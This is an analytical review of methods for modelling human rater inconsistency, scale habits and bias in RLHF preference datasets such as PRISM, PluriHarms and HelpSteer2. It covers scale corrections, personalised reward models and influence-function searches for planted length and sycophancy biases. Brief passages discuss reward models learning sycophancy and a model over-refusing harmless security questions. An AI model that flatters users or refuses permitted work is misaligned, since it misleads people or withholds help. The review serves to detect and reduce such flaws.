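Unlike bandit players, raters often get no feedback, so the learning rate (α) has no effect. When companies audit raters, α could carry over only if raters responded to audits as they respond to wins and losses in a game. That is more likely if audits and the game give feedback about equally often and equally accurately, and if the right answer changes about as often in both. Eckstein and colleagues' averages show how much the choice of game could matter. In the earlier audit example, a rater comes to favor the shorter response B once the expected bonus for brevity exceeds 0.5.

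| Game used to estimate α | Average α from good outcomes | Expected bonus after three audits | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button game | 0.07 | 0.20 | A |
| Butterfly game | 0.22 | 0.53 | B, narrowly |
| Box game | 0.77 | 0.99 | B |

All three predictions concern the same group of people. To predict how raters will respond to audits, a developer would do better to vary the feedback during labeling itself and measure how much the raters' labels change.

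## Fitting a scale correction to 1,394 raters

Developers can also skip the laboratory tasks and fit a simple model to the ratings, as long as they know who gave each one. Suppose the shorter response wins 30% of the comparisons in a dataset. Every rater may have picked it 30% of the time, or 30% of the raters may have picked it every time and the others never. Developers can't tell these cases apart unless each label records who gave it.

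Many public datasets, including HelpSteer2, leave out rater identities. For HelpSteer2, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used each annotation's position in the record as a stand-in for a rater, although the first annotations of two pairs may come from different people.

### A dataset that keeps rater identities

PRISM attaches a pseudonymous ID to every rating, and each ID links to a survey of the person's background and what they want from an AI. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four responses from different models and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. The conversation then continued with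 the top-rated model, which gave two responses to rate at each turn. This produced 68,371 rated responses, or about 46 per person.

A few other datasets keep IDs too, but *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes PRISM as the only public one that combines lasting IDs with preference profiles, numerical ratings and several responses per prompt. It notes that one user can give a response 85 and another can give it 40. The two may disagree about the response, or one may be generous and the other harsh. Kirk and colleagues warn that slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are, and that the slider adds noise to each person's own scores.

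PRISM also deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good response. Without a standard for correct ratings, the data can show how raters differ but not which of them make errors.

### How the correction works

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tries to separate how people use the slider from how good the responses are. The model for each rater is:

score = slope × reward + offset + error

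The reward comes from a single reward model that Raj trained on the pooled preferences of PRISM raters. The offset is the rater's score for a response of average reward, so a generous rater has a high offset. The slope is the number of slider points the rater adds for each extra point of reward. Because all raters share the same reward scores, their slopes are identifiable relative to one another.

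The slope is related to choice consistency (β) but is not the same thing. A rater who adds 20 points per unit of reward, with a typical error of 40, ranks pairs as reliably as one who adds 10 with a typical error of 20. Raj estimates one error size for all raters, so the method doesn't measure how their error sizes differ.

Raj first fits a straight line to the scores of each of the 1,394 raters who gave at least six ratings. To find out how much raters' slopes truly differ, Raj subtracts the average error variance, V, from the variance of the fitted slopes. The remainder, τ², is 26.2. The same calculation for offsets gives 115.7, so raters' true slopes and offsets have standard deviations of about 5 and 11 points.

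The last step pulls each rater's estimate toward the average, as hierarchical estimation does. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

τ² / (τ² + V)

For a slope, V = σ²/(n × variance of the rewards), where n is the number of ratings and σ is the typical error, 23.5 points. For an offset, V = σ²/n.

Each rater in this analysis gave between 6 and 144 ratings. Suppose one rater who gave 6 ratings and another who gave 144 both have a fitted offset of 80 and a fitted slope of 20. Suppose also that the average offset across raters is 60, the average slope is 10, and the rewards have a variance of 1.

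| | 6 ratings | 144 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| V | 92.0 | 3.8 |
| Weight on the rater's own offset | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Offset after shrinking | 71.1 | 79.4 |
| Weight on the rater's own slope | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Slope after shrinking | 12.2 | 18.7 |

The rater with six ratings ends up with a nearly average slope, however unusual that person really is.

This weight has the same formula as reliability in Katahira and colleagues' example. For someone with 46 ratings, it would be about 0.9 for the offset and 0.7 for the slope. But PRISM took participants 70 minutes on average, so these figures don't show that people would use the slider the same way weeks later.

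### How much the predictions improve

Raj tested the method by predicting ratings held back from the fit and measuring the root-mean-square error, which is roughly how far off a typical prediction is in slider points.

| Correction | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate fit for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate fits, shrunk toward the average | 23.33 |

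The shrunken fits had 8.58% less error than the common correction (95% interval 7.59% to 9.42%). Most of the improvement came from fitting each rater separately, and shrinking added the last 0.4 points. The typical error is still large, at 23 points, so a rater's scale habits explain only a small part of the reward model's error.

Shrinking helps most when ratings are scarce. Separate fits needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common correction, while shrunken fits beat it with five or more. At about three ratings, the shrunken fits did worse than the common correction. Predictions improved for 71.9% of raters and got worse for 28.1%. Raj warns that the method can misjudge people with truly extreme habits and few ratings, and recommends checking them separately when they matter for a decision.

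The gain was 7.55% when Raj tested the corrections on later ratings, and 5.88% when the test held back whole conversations. The smaller gain in the second test suggests that part of what looks like a rater's personal habit comes from the conversation. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and a reward model trained on comparisons mainly learns how responses to the same prompt differ. Someone who asked questions that every model answered badly could therefore get a low offset without being a harsh rater. A rival method that groups raters into learned types had a larger gain, 8.13%, in the test that held back whole conversations.

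The method also worked on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of harm across 150 prompts, with a gain of 9.66%. If everyone rated every prompt, as the total suggests, differences in prompts can't explain the offsets. A high offset may still reflect an opinion, since some people believe more things are harmful.

The result was much weaker on MultiPref, which is the closest of the tested datasets to ordinary preference labels. Its raters compared responses on a five-point scale. A formula that had predicted the PRISM gain to within 0.2 percentage points predicted a gain of 18% on MultiPref, but the actual gain was 0.47%. According to Raj, this happened because a five-point preference scale violates the method's assumption that ratings are normally distributed.

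### Reward models that made the method fail

Raj found that the correction greatly increased the error of some reward models on HelpSteer2. The dataset does not identify its raters, so Raj treated its five scored qualities (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) as if they were five raters. Raj trained several language models to predict the coherence scores, then applied the correction. It reduced the error by 42% with Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B.

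The coherence predictions from Llama and Yi fell in a narrow range, which left little variation for fitting a slope. When Raj trained the same models on verbosity instead, the correction reduced the coherence error by about 43% for both.

These failures involved scoring categories rather than people, so they don't show that the method would fail for real raters. On PRISM and PluriHarms, the method helped with all three reward models that Raj tried. But the failures do suggest that a fitted slope can depend on the reward model as much as on the rater.

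### Mostly generosity and harshness

To see which part of the correction mattered, Raj applied the offset and slope separately on PRISM. Correcting only the offset reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting only the slope reduced it by 0.74%. Correcting the slope as well as the offset increased the reduction by about one percentage point.

Raj also shuffled the reward scores so that they no longer carried information about the responses. Correcting the offset still improved predictions, but the gain from the slope depended on real scores. Most of the improvement therefore comes from knowing whether a person tends to give high or low scores, which their average rating shows without a reward model. For the harm ratings, correcting either the offset or the slope alone made predictions worse, and only correcting both improved them.

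The offset cancels out when a rater compares two responses, so only the slope could affect a preference label. The slope is hard to interpret because a low value may mean that the rater uses a narrow part of the slider, pays little attention or disagrees with the reward model. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes to differences in what people value, so a developer who treated a low slope as carelessness would often be wrong.

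Raters' backgrounds can't replace the individual fits. Raj compared the slopes and offsets with age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variation.

### Why the ranking stays the same

Under the correction, a rater's predicted scores for two responses differ by

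slope × (reward of A − reward of B)

If the slope is positive, the response with the higher reward gets the higher score. In the orchid example, A has a reward of 1.5 and B has 1. A generous rater with a slope of 20 and an offset of 60 would score them 90 and 80. A harsh rater with a slope of 5 and an offset of 30 would score them 37.5 and 35. The rater with a loss sensitivity (λ) of 2 prefers B, which no offset can reproduce if the slope is positive.

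Raj proves this in general, and the data are consistent with the proof. The share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.34% with either the common correction or the individual ones.

A negative slope would reverse the order of every pair, including those where the rater agrees with everyone else. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinking, and it was close to zero. Shrinking can also hide a reversal. With the invented averages above, it would change a fitted slope of −10 to 5.6 for a rater with six ratings, but only to −7.4 for a rater with 144. Raj's method can therefore find raters who use the scale unusually, but not raters who prefer the wrong answer.

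### When the size of a score matters

Because later training also depends on the size of the reward gap, the correction could still change the language model. Raj offers three pieces of evidence for this.

The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7% on average. The median change was close to zero, because a minority of raters accounted for the improvement.

Raj also trained a language model by reinforcement learning. The results collapsed with uncorrected rewards once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, but not with corrected rewards. This is the most direct evidence that the sizes matter.

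Finally, Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on the relabeled pairs. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model in a single run, and by 12.9 points for a Mistral model over seven runs. The correction may not have caused these gains. If Raj scored both responses in a pair with the same rater's correction, the uncorrected rewards would have given almost identical new labels. In that case, the gains may have come from replacing people's choices with the reward model's.

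### Letting raters rank responses differently

A model can represent someone who prefers B only if it lets raters weigh qualities differently. In the method of Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, the reward model gives each response several component scores instead of one. All raters share the components, but each has a personal set of weights, which are zero or more and add up to 1:

reward for a rater = weight 1 × component 1 + weight 2 × component 2 + …

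The developer trains the components and the weights together. For a new rater, they keep the components fixed and fit only the weights, which takes far fewer labels than training a new reward model.

Suppose one component measures merit and another subtracts flaws. Response A scores 3 on the first and −1.5 on the second, and response B scores 1 and 0. A rater who weights the components equally values A at 0.75 and B at 0.5. A rater with weights of one-third and two-thirds values A at 0 and B at 0.33, and so prefers B, as the rater with λ = 2 does. In practice, the components aren't labeled, and we can't tell from the weights whether this rater exaggerates the flaws or is right to weight them more heavily.

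LoRe's weights can't be negative, so it also fits a rater poorly when they dislike something a component rewards, unless another component rewards the opposite. Freedman (2026) removed this restriction in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, but tested the change only on simulated raters.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 1,286 PRISM raters with about four training examples each. It predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, compared with 62.5% for one pooled reward model. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a smaller language model in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, and the gain disappeared. LoRe scored 60.0% and the pooled model 60.1%, while their own method, which allows for uncertainty in each rater's weights, scored 61.8%.

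Bose and colleagues also used a dataset of summaries with more labels per person, which might be expected to help. Its 40 workers had each labeled about 4,000 pairs. With 150 training examples from each of the workers used to learn the components, LoRe scored 66.5% and the pooled model 63.7%. In Lee and colleagues' version, LoRe scored 61.7% and the pooled model 60.9%.

*PRISM-X* tested a different kind of personal tuning with returning participants, who talked to the models without knowing which was which. They rated the model tuned to their own earlier ratings only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the one tuned to everyone's.

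## When inconsistent raters also lean in one direction

Raj's correction shows whether a person tends to give high or low scores, but not whether erratic raters lean differently from steady ones. If they do, measuring how erratic a rater is could help predict which way that rater pushes a reward model. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026), also circulated as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues report that people whose harm ratings varied more within a topic also rated content as less harmful on average.

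### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether a label expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine labels. They distinguish four kinds of response.

| Kind | What happens | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real preference but answers anyway | Scores for the same item change a lot over time | Drop it or give it less weight |
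| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Rewording the item changes the score | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task or the scale, or takes a word such as "helpful" to mean something else | Illogical scores, or groups that interpret an item differently | Fix the task or screen the raters |
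| Genuine preference | The rater has real values or tastes on the matter | Scores stay stable | Train on it |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from a 1964 study by Philip Converse. He found that many people's answers to many policy questions had almost no correlation with the answers they gave at other times. Evidence for constructed preferences includes experiments in which people chose differently when told of a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% mortality rate.

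A non-attitude looks like zero choice consistency (β) on only some items, so fitting a single β per rater would hide it. The usual model fits a constructed preference even less well, because the value of the response itself changes with the wording.

Raters can be consistent and still give bad labels. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass every consistency check. The orchid rater with a loss sensitivity (λ) of 2 would also pass, because they reverse the intended ranking in the same way each time.

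### One greeting, three scores

One PRISM participant typed "Hello" on three occasions and got the same reply each time: "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The participant scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because they could not think of any preference that would explain the scores.

They found 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the constructed preferences, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four were measurement artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. The last was a genuine but unsettled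 preference.

The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or a writing task. They considered the type of content when classifying each case, which weakens this pattern as evidence. PRISM participants also scored responses side by side, so the same greeting could have looked worse next to a livelier one.

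The paper reports two rates of inconsistency for PRISM, 19.91% (136 of 683 pairs of scores) and 54.9% (24,138 of 43,933 pairs). Both count pairs in which one person's scores were at least 15 points apart, but the larger set requires only the prompts to be similar, so the responses can differ. In Kirk and colleagues' design, up to four models answered each opening prompt, which gives up to six pairs of responses to an identical prompt. If one response is good and the other is poor, a careful rater should score them more than 15 points apart, so the 54.9% is not a rate of inconsistency.

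The 683 pairs are near-duplicates in both prompt and response, so their 19.91% inconsistency rate is closer to what we want. But only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so we can't turn the 44 cases into a rate. People who got the same reply twice may also be unusual.

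### The same request in different words

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected the harm ratings that Raj also used. Each of 100 raters in the United States read the same 150 prompts, imagined an AI answering each one helpfully and accurately, and rated the harm from 0 to 100. The scale ran from a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 to a request for help with child trafficking at 100, and raters used their own values to place each prompt between the two.

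No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. In four other pairs, they considered one prompt clearly worse. In 7.9% of 392 cases, a rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points lower.

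The reactor prompts may not have been equivalent, since their average scores were 79.6 and 64.7. If most people find one version more alarming, the gap partly reflects a shared reading of the words rather than inconsistency in individual raters. The pair about finding security flaws in an app is better evidence of inconsistency, because its averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart.

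Similarity judgments seem steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. No score moved by more than one point on a five-point scale, though one point is a quarter of that scale's range, equivalent to 25 points on the PluriHarms slider. Different raters agreed only modestly on overall similarity (0.37, where 1 is perfect), so people can disagree with one another while being consistent with themselves.

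### The inconsistency ratio

To compare raters, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated a ratio for each person and each harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 possible themes, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each theme with at least five prompts, they divided the variance of a rater's scores within the theme by the average variance of random sets of that rater's scores. They drew these sets from the whole dataset and matched their size to the theme, so for a theme with five prompts they repeatedly drew five scores. If the variance was 400 within the theme and averaged 800 in the random sets, the ratio would be 0.5.

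A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores for prompts on the same theme are no closer together than scores for random prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a lower ratio as a sign of more valid preferences. Most raters had an average ratio below 1. The averages formed a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad raters.

Raters' average ratios correlated at −0.65 with their average harm ratings. With about 97 raters, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.75 to −0.52, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. The more consistent half scored harm 13.19 points higher than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, and that weighting everyone equally therefore makes the combined judgment more permissive too.

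This matters most when developers use the scores directly, for instance to decide which requests a model should refuse. It may not affect preference labels, because scoring everything 13 points lower cancels out in comparisons, as Raj's offset does. Permissive raters' labels would lean only if they also gave harm less weight relative to qualities such as usefulness. We can't tell from PluriHarms whether they do, because its raters judged single prompts rather than choosing between responses.

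### What the 18.6% counts

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. They report in the main text that removing inconsistent raters changed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when panels came from the consistent half and for 11 when they came from the inconsistent half.

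Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3% and 11 is 7.3%. Together they make 28 prompts, or 18.67%, which becomes 18.6% if truncated rather than rounded. The paper doesn't explain the calculation, but the published figure is probably the sum of the two results.

The sum, 18.7%, is roughly the share of prompts on which consistent and inconsistent raters reach opposite verdicts. When both halves of the pool agree on a prompt, the whole pool reaches the same verdict. A half's verdict can therefore differ from the whole pool's only when the halves disagree, and apart from chance in the sampling, both halves can't differ from it on the same prompt. Removing the inconsistent raters changes only 11.3% of verdicts.

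Even 11.3% is probably high for ordinary data. Removing half the raters would raise the average score by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the groups. A shift of that size mainly affects prompts already near the cutoff, and Li and colleagues chose many of those, aiming for 64% of the prompts to come from the middle three of 11 levels of intended harm.

### Less room at the top of the scale

The link between consistency and severity might come partly from the limits of the scale. Someone who thinks a prompt deserves about 95 can't go much higher, so their scores for severe prompts will bunch together. The same thing happens at the bottom. Among the pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6.2, and 89% of raters scored them within 15 points of each other. Only 63% did so for the security pair, which was near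 the middle of the scale.

Dividing by a random baseline removes some differences in how people use the scale. If one rater adds 30 points to every score and never reaches the ceiling of 100, neither variance changes. If another compresses all their scores into half the range, both variances fall to a quarter and the ratio stays the same. But the baseline doesn't fully correct for a ceiling that affects some themes more than others.

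Suppose two raters rank 15 prompts in the same order. The strict rater gives each prompt 30 points more than the lenient one, up to the maximum of 100.

| Theme | Lenient rater's scores | Ratio | Strict rater's scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0.31 | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.05 |
| Child safety | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0.31 | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.05 |
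| Privacy | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0.31 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0.59 |
| Average | | 0.31 | | 0.23 |

The strict rater looks more consistent, although neither rater has made a random error. The ceiling reduces the variance within the two severe themes by more than it reduces the variance of the random sets, so the ratios for those themes fall. The privacy scores vary as much as before, but the random sets vary less, so the privacy ratio rises.

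The average could also move the other way. With one severe theme and two mild ones like privacy, the lenient rater would still average 0.31, but the strict rater would average 0.35. Depending on the mix of themes, the ceiling can therefore create a false link between severity and consistency, hide a real one, or have little effect.

Researchers could estimate its effect by simulating raters who differ only in strictness, giving them the real mix of prompts and calculating the ratios in the same way. If the simulated correlation were close to −0.65, little of the observed correlation would be left for inconsistency to explain.

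### Different harms within one theme

Prompts on the same theme can also differ in how harmful they are, which is a larger problem. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request at 11 levels, from harmless to clearly harmful. For example, one version might ask how a lock works and another how to pick one without leaving a trace. The intended level correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings, so raters noticed much of the difference.

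Suppose a theme contains five prompts about hacking, from a harmless question to a plan for an attack. A careful rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If this rater's scores vary just as much across the whole dataset, the ratio is 1, the value that Ghafouri and colleagues associate with weak or absent preferences. Another rater sees the word "hack" and gives all five a 90. That rater's ratio is 0, the best possible, but their average harm score is 90, compared with the careful rater's 50.

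If some raters react mainly to the topic and others distinguish between requests, the data could show the reported correlation even if the "inconsistent" raters were the better judges. Removing them would leave the developer with raters who object to whole topics, and a model trained on their ratings might refuse harmless questions about security.

One improvement would be to subtract each prompt's average rating from every score before calculating the variances, which would remove the differences in harm that most raters agree on. A rater who distinguishes degrees of harm more sharply than average would still look somewhat inconsistent. Having raters score exactly the same prompt twice would be better, because the harm can't differ between the two ratings.

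Even a perfect measure of consistency would not show which group is wrong, because participants applied their own values and the dataset has no correct scores. A developer with a written safety policy could have an expert apply it to the 150 prompts. Each rater's average difference from the expert's scores would then measure their lean directly.

### Who is inconsistent

If background or personality predicted inconsistency, developers could screen raters before they start rating. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this with 2,216 ratios from 97 raters. Their predictors were race, gender, sexuality, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online toxicity and three psychological factors. The factors summarized questionnaires on subjects such as values, moral views and empathy.

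None of these predicted the ratio at the 5% significance level. Gender came closest, with women's ratios 0.044 higher on average (p < 0.1). An analysis of PRISM also found only effects too small to be useful. Li and colleagues also found that demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in the harm ratings themselves, compared with 27.3% for features of the prompts.

None of the predictors came from a gambling or learning task, so the study provides no evidence on whether a fitted β, λ or learning rate (α) would do better. A sample of 97 raters would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.28, the strongest for randomness in Eckstein and colleagues' learning games. A weaker correlation would probably go undetected.

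Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not a stable trait and can't be predicted in advance. Their evidence supports the claim about prediction well for the traits they measured, but they had no retest to show whether inconsistency is stable. Their statistical model does suggest that the theme matters more than the rater, since the variance was 0.036 between themes and 0.008 between raters, with a residual of 0.026.

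From these figures, a rater's ratio on one theme would have a reliability of only about 0.24 for comparing raters. Averaging over 23 themes, roughly the number per rater, would raise that to 0.88 if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, since one prompt can belong to several themes. Still, raters may differ fairly consistently within a session, even though their age and politics don't predict these differences.

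The researchers did not train reward models with and without the inconsistent raters' labels, so their results don't show whether removing those raters, or giving them less weight, would improve a reward model.

### Inattention and richer noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these raters were paying attention, since Li and colleagues had already excluded eight people who failed any of three attention checks. The remaining raters also recognized clear cases, giving obviously harmful prompts an average of 92 and obviously harmless ones an average of 7. Inattention should have affected those scores too, not only the scores for reworded prompts.

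A rough calculation supports part of this reply. If raters moved the slider at random 4% of the time and otherwise gave each prompt its average score, large gaps would appear in about 5% of cases for the Goldman Sachs pair, which matches the data. But they would appear in only about 3% of cases for the reactor and security pairs, where the real figures were 24% and 22%. Random lapses alone therefore can't explain the results.

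Skimming could explain more of them. Someone who reads quickly might recognize a prompt about a car bomb or a résumé but miss that two technical requests mean the same thing. The attention checks wouldn't exclude many such people. Even someone who rated one prompt in ten at random would pass all three checks 78% of the time, assuming each check accepted any score between 40 and 60.

Another objection is that developers don't need new categories of response, only a better model of the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to this idea. The errors they describe follow patterns, such as a reaction to particular words, and they suggest that future models could represent those patterns explicitly, using behavioral science to choose which ones to include.

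For example, a developer could fit a parameter for how much alarming wording raises each rater's harm scores. The developer would need raters to score the same request in several wordings to estimate this parameter, and to score exact repeats to separate it from random error. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

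Collecting 20 repeats from a rater takes little effort but gives only a rough measure of that person. If someone making two-way choices gives the same answer on 14 of 20 repeats, the 95% interval for their true rate of doing so runs from about 50%, the rate expected from tossing a coin, to 90%. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would take about 80 repeats.

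## Tracing errors to labels instead of raters

A rater with a consistent bias would pass a test of repeated items, however many repeats it contained. A developer can also search directly for distorted labels, or for errors in the finished reward model, without modeling the raters. Fitting a parameter to each rater is worthwhile only if it works better than these searches.

### Lowering β for labels that look biased

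Horter and colleagues use a language model as a judge to set the choice consistency (β) of each label. The judge reads the prompt, both responses and the choice, then estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label's β is

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the value of D at which β equals one-half, and k sets how steeply β falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and a label with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. On their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.40, which gives 0.998 and 0.000006. In practice, then, the method mostly keeps labels or discards them.

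D depends on the response the rater chose, because a question can invite a mistake that the rater avoids. In a famous example, most people who read that Linda studied philosophy and cared about discrimination say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. A rater who gets this right provides an especially useful label. When Horter and colleagues based β only on how likely the question was to cause a bias, the method stopped working.

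Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger known biases. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 on 29 biases. They created the labels without human raters, pairing a correct answer with a biased one for each question and generating three labels that favored the biased answer for every one that favored the correct answer. They trained reward models on these labels, used the reward models to train language models, and measured how often the language models answered correctly.

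| Language model | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Trained with the same β for every label | about 1.8% | 9% to 10% |
| Trained with a separate β for each label | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Changing the shared β made no difference, because three-quarters of the labels still favored the biased answer. With separate β values of 0.95 and 0.05, one correct label initially outweighs three biased ones by about six to one. On the BRU test, which had only 21 questions, the gain over the untrained model was not significant.

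The method failed on biases that the judge couldn't recognize. For the 21 CogBias types on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types on which the judge was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy was at most one point higher.

Correcting the judge's direction used 20 known examples per bias, or 580 for CogBias. A developer would also have to know which biases to look for.

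After this correction, the judge identified the biased answer in 82.2% of CogBias validation pairs, and a stronger judge did so in 98.0% of BRU pairs. Both figures exceed the trained models' accuracy, so using the judge's choices instead of the simulated labels might have worked better, but Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random βs. Real labels are less likely to have a 75% error rate, and they contain information about people's preferences that a judge may lack.

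The method doesn't require knowing which rater made each choice. A developer who does know could average D over each rater's choices. Fitting a loss sensitivity (λ) to each rater would then be worthwhile only if λ predicted errors better than that average.

### How one label changes a reward model

An influence function estimates how a reward model's loss on a set of trusted comparisons would change if one training label counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply it to preference labels. For a model with one parameter, the formula is

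influence = −(slope of trusted loss × slope of label's loss) / curvature of training loss

The slopes measure how each loss changes as the parameter increases, and the curvature measures how strongly the other labels hold the parameter in place. A real reward model has millions of parameters, so each slope becomes a long list of numbers and the curvature becomes a huge matrix, which Min and colleagues approximate.

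In the orchid example, the only parameter is the gap between A and B. Suppose the developer has 1,000 labels, half of them from raters with λ = 2. The reward model learns a gap of −0.22 and gives A a 44.6% chance of winning. Suppose also that trusted raters choose A 62.2% of the time.

- The slope of the trusted loss is 0.446 − 0.622, or about −0.177.
- The curvature is 0.446 × 0.554, or 0.247.
- The slope of a label's loss is 0.446 if the label favors B and −0.554 if it favors A.

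A label for B therefore has an influence of 0.32, and a label for A has an influence of −0.40. A positive value means the label makes the reward model worse on the trusted comparisons.

All labels for B get the same influence, including those from undistorted raters, who choose B 38% of the time. High influence is therefore a reason to check a label but doesn't prove that the rater made a mistake.

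The trusted comparisons must also come from outside the pool. Otherwise the slope of the trusted loss would be zero, and no label would look harmful.

### Searching for planted biases

Min and colleagues planted biases in 15,000 labels from Anthropic's dataset of helpful responses. In one experiment, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer response. In another, they reversed 4.17% to favor the more sycophantic one, as scored by language models. Their trusted comparisons were pairs in which people had preferred the shorter or less sycophantic response.

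A planted length-bias label had a higher influence than an untouched label 80% of the time, and a planted sycophancy label did 71% of the time. Other ways of ranking the labels, such as by the reward model's confidence, reached about 60%. Min and colleagues don't report how well the difference in length would have done by itself, although it is the obvious simple baseline for length bias.

Checking labels by hand would be harder than these figures suggest. To catch 80% of the planted length labels, a developer would have to flag about 5,500 labels, and only one in seven would be planted. To catch the same share of the planted sycophancy labels, they would have to flag about 7,800, and only one in sixteen would be planted.

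The top of the list is more useful. Min and colleagues also ran the method on the original labels and had four people judge the 100 pairs with the highest influence without showing them the original choices. In the search for length bias, 47 of the 100 labels were wrong by their judgments, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. In the search for sycophancy, the counts were 55 and 33. Two of the four judges had co-written the paper.

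The method's findings depend largely on which trusted comparisons it uses. When Min and colleagues used pairs in which the longer response was better, the length-biased labels they had planted outranked untouched ones only 20% of the time, so the ranking was mostly backwards. With short-answer pairs from HelpSteer2, the planted labels ranked higher 62% of the time. About 50 well-chosen comparisons were enough. However, a developer who includes only pairs where the shorter response wins will also flag some labels that correctly favor a longer one.

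Reversing the suspicious labels had mixed results. In the length experiment, reversing the top 6.56% raised accuracy from 49.9% to 59.4% on pairs where the shorter response was better, and lowered it from 44.9% to 40.8% on the others. Over both groups, accuracy rose from 47% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The model trained on the original labels also scored 49%. In the sycophancy experiment, the largest correction raised overall accuracy from 64% to 70%. However, the test had only 321 pairs, and 171 of them had guided the correction.

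### Adding up one rater's labels

If a developer knows which rater gave each label, they can add up the influences of each rater's labels. Suppose a rater with λ = 2 supplied 100 of the 1,000 orchid labels, 27 for A and 73 for B. The influences of those 100 labels add up to about 12.6. For an undistorted rater who gave 62 labels for A and 38 for B, the total is about −12.6.

Dividing the total by 1,000 gives a predicted drop of about 0.0126 in the loss on the trusted comparisons when the distorted rater is removed. Retraining without that rater's 100 labels lowers the loss by 0.0132. A fitted β, λ or learning rate (α) would have to predict this change.

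*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) compared summed influence estimates with the results of actual retraining. Crowdworkers had written the dataset's sentences to agree with, contradict or be neutral toward a given sentence. The ranking of workers by total estimated influence correlated at 0.77 to 0.86 with the actual effects of removing each worker's sentences. The number of sentences a worker had written did not predict their influence. Some workers improved the model on one genre of text and made it worse on another, so a single score per worker would have hidden part of their effect.

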